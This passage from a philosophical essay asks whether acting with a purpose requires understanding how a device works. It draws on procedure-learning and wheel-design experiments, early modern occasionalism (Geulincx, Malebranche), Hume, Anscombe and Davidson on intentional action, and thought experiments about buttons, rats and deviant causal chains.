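The description in the first experiments contained several kinds of information, any of which might have made the difference. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them by giving four groups different information before they worked out the procedures. One group learned how the controls and parts were connected, along with the *Star Trek* story. A second learned the connections without the story, with neutral names for the parts and no explanation of what the parts were for. A third read about the weapon's imaginary physics, including its antimatter power source and why it had to store energy, but learned nothing about the controls. The fourth was told nothing about the inside of the device.

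People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions to deal with each situation, with or without the story. Those who had read only the physics needed 17.7, and those with no information needed 24.3. Kieras found no reliable effect of the story. The physics may have helped a little, but the gap between 17.7 and 24.3 could easily be due to chance because each of those groups had only five people.

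The useful facts were therefore about which control lies on which path. The doorbell equivalent is knowing that the button completes a circuit that drives the striker. Knowing why a coil attracts iron is like knowing the physics of the weapon, which helped the operator little or not at all. Both are kinds of knowledge about mechanism, but a user who has to get a device working can often manage by knowing roughly what leads to what. Someone designing a new doorbell would presumably need the physics as well.

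This makes it harder for the sceptic to say how much understanding a purpose requires. If the standard is knowledge that helps an operator, it doesn't require most of what we would call a proper explanation of the device. The rote group still fails to meet it, though its members spent the whole experiment trying to make a light flash, as Kieras and Bovair had asked. What they said aloud makes sense only if we suppose they were trying to do this.

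### A faster wheel without a better theory

People can also improve a device without understanding it much better. In an experiment at the Catholic University of Lille, 70 students, in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. They could slide a weight along each of the wheel's four spokes. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

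Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when the weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is high and towards the front. After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast.

On their last attempts, the first students in each chain got the wheel to an average of about 124 metres an hour, and the fifth students got it to 146. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The students' predictions didn't improve. The first students got an average of 4.6 pairs right out of ten and the fifth got 4.5, a little better than guessing.

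In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at much the same rate as before. Most theories were incomplete or wrong, and only six of the 56 students who inherited one got a theory that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory that mentioned only the distance of the weights from the axle understood that factor better than students with no theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. They mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced one would do.

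François Osiurak and colleagues give understanding a larger role, arguing that people improve technology partly by reasoning about the physical properties of objects, which they call technical reasoning. In 2021 they reported a partial replication of the wheel experiment in which understanding rose as performance improved. The original results are also compatible with this view, because the students didn't place the weights at random. They tended to keep the centre of mass in the middle or move it up and forward, which suggests that they had some useful intuitions from the start.

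The disagreement is about how technology improves over generations, and neither position supports the sceptic. Each student moved the weights to make the wheel go faster, whether they understood why this worked, had a mistaken theory, or copied the best arrangement so far and changed one weight to see what happened.

The prediction test also sets a fairly low standard of understanding. Someone who has noticed that wheels go faster with their weights near the axle can answer half the questions without knowing why. That is only action-outcome knowledge, so the students' low scores suggest that people can successfully improve a device even when their knowledge of this kind is patchy.

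### How far people resemble the rat

Neither a rat pressing a lever nor a customer using a vending machine knows the steps inside the device that produce the result. But the evidence about people comes from ratings, drawings and predictions, which we can't get from a rat, so nobody has compared the two on the same test. The customer also knows a little about the inside of the machine, at least that it contains chocolate and that something has to push the chocolate out.

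The rote group that had to discover how to make the light flash is probably the closest human parallel to an animal in a new apparatus. Like Thorndike's cats, these people began with many useless actions and dropped them with practice. They needed an average of 23 actions for each fault in their first round, 11 in the second and 8 in the third. Thorndike took gradual improvement in his cats as evidence that they weren't working things out. Because these averages combine five people and eight faults, individuals may have made sudden discoveries that don't appear in them. Still, an observer who had only the counts could wrongly conclude that these people, who obviously had a purpose, were merely stumbling on the right movement.

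The people's comments, unlike the counts, show that they were using general knowledge about devices and those who make them. Most guessed that the switch on the far left was for the power, some worked across the panel from left to right, and one or two assumed that every control must be there for a reason. Keil (2003) says in *Folkscience* that people have skeletal expectations about how things work and can fill them in when they need to. A rat, by contrast, has never met another lever box and has no reason to think that anyone designed this one. People's general knowledge explains why a person can often use an unfamiliar machine at the first attempt, but she would have had the same purpose if she had been forced to try everything.

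People also usually know where a device has to be for their action to work. The customer won't keep pressing the bare wall where the vending machine used to stand. This knowledge is somewhat relevant to purpose, because an agent who acts to get something must have some idea of what will bring it, though that idea can be about the wrong object, as it is for the woman waving at the washroom mirror. The knowledge matters more as evidence of purpose, because a customer who goes looking for the machine isn't just reacting to the sight of a button.

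Most people also know that machines can break. When no chocolate comes, the customer can suppose that this machine is faulty today without concluding that buttons never bring chocolate. She may press again, try another coin or look for an "out of order" sign. A rat that has known only a working lever can't easily tell a broken lever from one whose presses are no longer rewarded. After a failure, the person can therefore look less sensible than the rat, because someone who suspects a sticky button has a reason to press it 20 more times.

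Finally, people know whom to ask. Keil thinks this makes up for much of what they don't know, because they can judge who is likely to know and rely on them. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but suggests that formal scientists may not be so different and that science succeeds because they learn to draw on what others understand. A cyclist with a broken chain can take it to a shop, whereas a rat with a broken lever has no one to ask. This greatly affects what each can repair and learn to use next, but not why the cyclist was pedalling before the chain broke.

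Whether the rats and the customer differ in purpose depends on whether each wants the outcome and acts because they expect the action to bring it about. Rats vary in this. A rat that presses less once its pellets have become disgusting resembles the customer, who would stop buying chocolate if it began to make her ill. A rat that presses out of habit is more like someone who flicks a light switch during a power cut, even though that person may know exactly how the switch works.

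## The claim that an agent must know how its act is done

A person who presses a light switch probably can't say which nerves move her finger, even if she can describe every part of the switch. Several seventeenth-century philosophers concluded from this kind of ignorance that people don't move their own bodies. If they were right, the vending machine customer wouldn't have pressed the button, so she would be a poor counterexample to the sceptic.

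### Geulincx and Malebranche on moving a limb

The Flemish philosopher Arnold Geulincx thought it impudent to say that he does what he doesn't know how to do. His tongue moves when he wants to speak and his feet when he wants to walk, but he has no idea which nerves carry the motion from his brain to his limbs, or how it reached his brain. His argument in the *Ethics* of 1665 runs roughly like this:

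1. A person does something only if he knows how it comes about.
2. Nobody knows how his limbs come to move when he wants them to.
3. So nobody moves his own limbs.
4. People can bake bread, write or make shoes only by moving their limbs.
5. So nobody does these things either.

According to Geulincx, God produces a person's bodily movements. The person only wishes for them to happen and watches the result, like a spectator of a machine he can't adjust.

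Geulincx argues that even an anatomist's knowledge of nerves doesn't meet this requirement. Anatomy might let him trace the motion part of the way, he says, but it doesn't direct him, because he moves just as promptly when he isn't thinking about it. This is a very high standard. An electrician who rings a doorbell while thinking about lunch isn't using her knowledge of circuits, so by this standard that knowledge wouldn't help her count as the one ringing the bell.

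Malebranche, in *The Search for Truth*, argued in a similar way about the arm. To move it, a person would have to send "animal spirits", a fine fluid that physiologists then believed in, through the right nerves to the right muscles. Yet people who have never heard of nerves move their arms with more skill than those who know anatomy best. Malebranche concluded that people only will the movement, and that God, who alone knows how to produce it, causes it. He added that a man who can't turn a tower upside down at least knows what he would have to do, whereas nobody knows how to use animal spirits to move a finger.

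Malebranche's example of the tower seems to count against him. Knowing how to turn over a tower doesn't enable anyone to do it, and people who know nothing about animal spirits can still move their fingers. He also argued that a true cause must have a necessary connection with its effect, and that only God's will has one, but that argument doesn't depend on what people know.

Geulincx compares us to a baby in a cradle. The baby wants the cradle rocked, and its mother rocks it. The baby would be wrong to conclude that it had rocked the cradle itself just because the rocking came when it wanted. Geulincx thinks we make the same mistake about our arms, since our only evidence that we move them is that they move when we want them to.

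Geulincx is right that doing something takes more than wanting it and then getting it. But knowledge of the nerves can't be what is missing. We ordinarily say that the mother rocks the cradle and the baby doesn't, although she may know no more about her nerves than the baby knows about its own. Geulincx accepts that the mother doesn't really rock the cradle either, so his principle doesn't explain the difference between mother and baby that made the example persuasive.

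He offered the principle as self-evident. Scribano, in *Quod nescis quomodo fiat, id non facis. Occasionalism against Descartes?*, traces it to the ancient physician Galen, who wondered how a small boy can repeat the word "bread" without knowing which muscles move his tongue. Galen counted more than three hundred muscles that obey the will, and he thought only a very wise maker could have arranged them. Scribano argues that the principle grew out of this belief that order in nature requires an intelligent mind. Anyone who doesn't share that belief has much less reason to accept the principle. In the 1860s an anonymous critic of Darwin thought it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, making a perfect machine doesn't require knowing how to make it. Most biologists would now accept something close to that view.

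The principle also fails to separate people from animals. Scribano describes how Pierre Chanet, a French physician writing in 1643, applied it to both. An arrow flies toward a target it can't see because an archer who can see the target has aimed it. Chanet thought that animals reach their goals by instinct in much the same way, with God as the archer. He thought the same of the ordinary movements of people's hands, because people don't know which muscles to use.

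The principle also allows people to have purposes. Geulincx says that God ordered him only to try, and that the intention is his own even though the outcome isn't. He describes a merchant who throws his goods into the sea during a storm to save himself. On Geulincx's view, the merchant wills his arms to move so that he can stay alive, but he doesn't move them. By the same reasoning, we would say that the customer had a purpose but didn't press anything, whereas the sceptic wants to conclude that the rat pressed the lever without a purpose.

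### Hume on the same ignorance

Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the seventh section of his first *Enquiry*, started from the same facts and drew a different conclusion. He wanted to know where we get the idea of a power that makes an effect follow its cause. One suggestion was that we feel such a power in ourselves whenever we decide to move and our limbs obey. Hume gave three reasons for doubting this:

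1. If we felt the power, we would understand how the mind acts on the body, and hardly anything in nature is more mysterious.
2. We would also know why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. In fact we know this only from experience. A man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it, and feels as much in command of it as a healthy man does.
3. Anatomy shows that the will first affects nerves, muscles and perhaps things still smaller. The movement we wanted comes at the end of a long series of events that we know nothing about.

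Hume concluded that we don't feel any power when we move. We learn from experience that our limbs usually move when we want them to, just as we learn that flames are hot.

Geulincx also mentioned paralysis. He noticed that his effort to move a limb is similar whether or not the limb responds, and inferred that the movement is never his own doing. Hume inferred only that we can't tell from the effort whether it will work. Hume's conclusion is more cautious, because a visitor presses a broken doorbell just as she presses a working one, and we don't conclude from this that nobody ever rings a bell.

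Hume also rejected the appeal to God. "We are got into fairy land", he wrote of the theory, and pointed out that we know no more about how a divine mind moves things than about how our own does. Geulincx could reply that God knows how, even if we don't, but that reply matters only to someone who already believes that doing something requires knowing how it comes about.

If Hume is right, people have only action-outcome knowledge of their own bodily movements. The customer expects her finger to move when she wants it to, and expects chocolate when she presses the button, because of what has happened before. She has far more experience with her finger than with the button, but she doesn't understand it any better.

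### Actions that need no means

The customer gets chocolate by pressing a button, and she presses the button by moving her finger. She usually doesn't do anything else in order to move her finger. In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto called such actions basic, meaning that a person doesn't do them by doing something else. There must be some basic actions, because if every action required first doing another, no one could ever start.

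If moving a finger is a basic action, Geulincx was wrong to demand that the agent know how she does it. He treated the nerves as means she must use, as a baker uses an oven. But she doesn't move her finger by firing a nerve. If a doctor asks a patient to activate a certain nerve in her forearm, she may be able to do so by clenching her fist, even though the nerve fires before the fist closes. The order of events in her arm therefore differs from the order in which she does one thing by doing another.

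Descartes gave a similar reply in a letter of 1648, which Scribano discusses. Antoine Arnauld had objected that the mind can't direct the animal spirits, since it isn't aware of directing them. Descartes answered that we are aware of what the mind does, which is to incline towards a particular movement. He said the structure of the body, which the mind may know nothing about, then produces that movement.

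In another sense the customer does know how to move her finger. She can do it when she likes, quickly or slowly, and can stop halfway. Malebranche's own observation about anatomists suggests that this ability doesn't depend on knowing about muscles.

The reply needs modifying for the vending machine. Getting chocolate isn't a basic action, so the customer needs some idea that pressing the button may bring it. Geulincx's principle therefore holds only in a weaker form, which requires action-outcome knowledge.

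The machine, not the customer, tests the coin, starts a motor and pushes the bar off its shelf. All of that happens after she has pressed the button, much as events in her nerves and muscles happen before her finger reaches it.

Using a tool requires knowing what to do with it, but not how it works. A carpenter can drive in a nail without knowing what makes steel hard. This is a reply to the objection that the customer ought to know about the machine because it is a tool, whereas her nerves are part of her. An agent does need to know more when she works some of the steps separately. A householder who lays a screwdriver across the bare wires to ring a bell has to know that joining them may ring it. So how much of a mechanism someone needs to know about depends on how much of it she operates herself, and the customer operates only a button.

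### Knowing what one is doing

Most recent claims that acting requires knowledge come from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), but she meant a very different kind of knowledge from Geulincx's. She held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." Someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing without having to watch herself to find out. Anscombe called this practical knowledge.

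An agent knows an action under a particular description. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith. He is then intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under *some* description, and many philosophers have agreed with him.

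Acting intentionally does require some understanding. If the customer doesn't know that the button completes a circuit, she doesn't complete the circuit intentionally, whereas an electrician who presses it to test the wiring does. But the customer's purpose is to buy chocolate, and she knows she is doing that.

Davidson doubted that acting intentionally requires even this much knowledge. He imagined a man who writes on a pad with carbon paper in it, trying to make ten legible copies. The man presses hard, but he doesn't know whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though he doesn't know that he is.

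A defender of Anscombe could say that the man will check the copies when he has finished and redo any that are too faint. If so, he does know that he is making ten copies, because he will keep going until he has them. This reply is reasonable when he can check his work and try again, but it doesn't help if he has only one chance.

The man with the carbon paper may know that pressure transfers pigment from the carbon sheet to the page beneath, and that each layer weakens the pressure, but he doesn't know whether he is succeeding. The customer knows that she is buying chocolate but doesn't know how the machine works. So even if Anscombe is right and Davidson is wrong, the knowledge that intentional action requires isn't knowledge of the mechanism.

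Kieran Setiya accepted that the carbon copies are a problem for Anscombe, and in *Reasons without Rationalism* he required belief instead of knowledge. But the man may not even believe that he is making ten copies. Setiya therefore required only that the agent believe he is doing at least one of the things he is doing intentionally. The man meets this condition because he believes that he is writing.

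Setiya adds a more demanding condition for acting for a reason. The agent must take something as her reason, which on his account involves believing, roughly, that a certain belief of hers helps to explain why she is acting. A rat presumably has no beliefs about its beliefs, so it can't act for a reason in this sense. For Hurley, acting for a reason requires only some flexibility about means and ends.

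Anscombe herself was willing to ascribe intentions to animals. When a cat crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird, we naturally say it does this because it is stalking the bird, although the cat can't express any knowledge of what it is doing. Perhaps Setiya is describing a more reflective kind of action than the cat's. In any case, on his account the rat lacks knowledge of itself. Teaching it about the wire behind the lever wouldn't give it that knowledge, and the customer can meet Setiya's condition without having heard of the wire.

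### When the result comes by the wrong route

Geulincx's baby wanted its cradle rocked and got what it wanted, but it didn't rock the cradle. Davidson faced a related problem, because he thought, as Ducasse had, that a belief and a desire together cause a purposive act. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber's belief and desire caused him to loosen his hold, but he didn't do it intentionally or for any purpose.

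Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The right mental states cause the right result, but in the wrong way. Davidson concluded that the causes have to act by the right sort of route, and he despaired of saying exactly what that is. In *The Appropriate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, Pears asks how, if at all, we should restrict the route from desire and belief to the movement in basic actions.

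*The Priority of Intentional Action* describes the usual view as requiring an intention to "appropriately" cause a movement of the body. The article argues that the idea of intentional action comes before the idea of intention, partly on evidence that children grasp them in that order. If so, we may not be able to explain "appropriately" without already relying on the idea of intentional action. Ducasse's test would have the same problem, but the problem concerns how beliefs and desires produce an act, not what the agent knows about a machine.

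In another example that Davidson discusses, events depart from the agent's plan after he acts. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him. He misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The shot caused the death the man intended, but it seems wrong to say without qualification that he killed his victim intentionally.

This example suggests a better argument for requiring understanding than any the sceptic has used so far. If an agent brings about a result intentionally only when it comes about by the route he had in mind, he must have had a route in mind. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed a condition of this kind in their 1994 account of intentional action, which requires that the result come about in a way that fits the agent's plan closely enough. For Mele, a plan represents what the agent is going to do and, unless the action is basic,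 the route by which he means to do it. So we need to know how much of the route the plan must include.

### A button with the wrong wiring

Suppose Owen is leaving a car park he has never used before. He presses a green button to raise the barrier, and the barrier goes up. He thinks a wire runs straight from the button to a motor, but he is wrong. The table gives six versions of what might really lie behind the button, with the verdict that seems most natural for each.

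| Behind the button | Does he press it to raise the barrier? | Does he raise the barrier intentionally? | Is his success luck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wire that takes a longer route than he supposes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A radio transmitter and no wire | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bell in a booth, where an attendant raises the barrier whenever it rings | Yes | Probably | No |
| A damaged cable, which cuts off the power when he presses; the barrier rises in a power cut | Yes | Doubtful | Mostly |
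| Nothing, but the click startles a pigeon, which flies into the booth and lands on the attendant's switch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing, and an arriving driver happens to raise the barrier at that moment | Yes | No, because he doesn't raise it | Yes |

Some people will disagree about the attendant or the damaged cable, but the answer to the first question is the same in every case. Owen wants and believes the same things and makes the same movement for the same reason, and nothing that happens after he presses can change that reason.

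The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes the intention with which someone acts from acting intentionally, though it suggests that the word probably doesn't have a different sense in each. Owen always presses the button with the intention of raising the barrier, but whether he raises it intentionally depends partly on what happens after he presses it.

His theory of the wiring is wrong from the start, but the answers to the second question become doubtful only in the case of the damaged cable, where pressing the button no longer raises the barrier in anything like the way the installers arranged. He is already mistaken about everything between the button and the motor in the radio transmitter case, and he has overlooked a person in the attendant case.

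The strangeness of the route doesn't matter either. Suppose the owner has trained a pigeon to land on the switch when it hears the click, and the pigeon has done this thousands of times without fail. Owen would be astonished to hear about it, yet he now seems to raise the barrier intentionally, much as he does when the attendant answers a bell. His success is no longer an accident, as it was with the untrained pigeon, because drivers can count on it.

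Mele and Moser's condition gives acceptable results here if Owen's plan is simply to press the button that controls the barrier. The radio, the attendant and the trained pigeon all fit that plan, and the startled pigeon doesn't. If the plan also includes his belief about the wire, he has more ways to be wrong about the route. The radio then departs from the plan, and we have to say that the departure is too small to matter. On either reading, he doesn't need to understand the wiring.

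The details matter more when the agent cares about them. An electrician might press the same button to send a current through an underground cable. If the button works by radio, she raises the barrier but doesn't do what she set out to do.

A plan can contain so little that almost any route to the goal fits it. Suppose a rat presses a lever, expecting only that food will follow. The dispenser is broken, but the clack of the lever makes a passing student drop a pellet into the tray. This fits the rat's plan, but the rat was lucky. A person can also be lucky when everything goes exactly to plan. Someone who guesses a four-digit code has one chance in 10,000 of opening the lock. If he guesses correctly, the lock opens as he meant it to, by his entering those digits. He entered them in order to open it, and he succeeded by luck, but it is much harder to say whether he opened it intentionally.

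So an act can fit the agent's plan and still succeed by luck. The man at the lock wouldn't have needed luck if he had known the code, which is action-outcome knowledge. He couldn't have learned the digits by studying the inside of the lock, unless the mechanism happened to reveal them. In other cases, mechanism knowledge can remove luck. Suppose an electrician finds Owen's barrier stuck, works out which two wires to join and raises it at the first attempt. Although she has never done this before, her success isn't just luck, as it would be if she had joined the same two wires at random.

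The same three questions have different answers for one of Thorndike's cats at different times. On its first trial, the cat may have been clawing at everything in order to get out. But it hit the loop by luck, and it didn't open the door intentionally, because it had no idea that the loop would open it. By its twenty-fourth trial, it was no longer relying on luck. If it then pulled the loop because it wanted to get out and expected pulling to work, it was arguably opening the door intentionally, even if it understood the catch no better than before.
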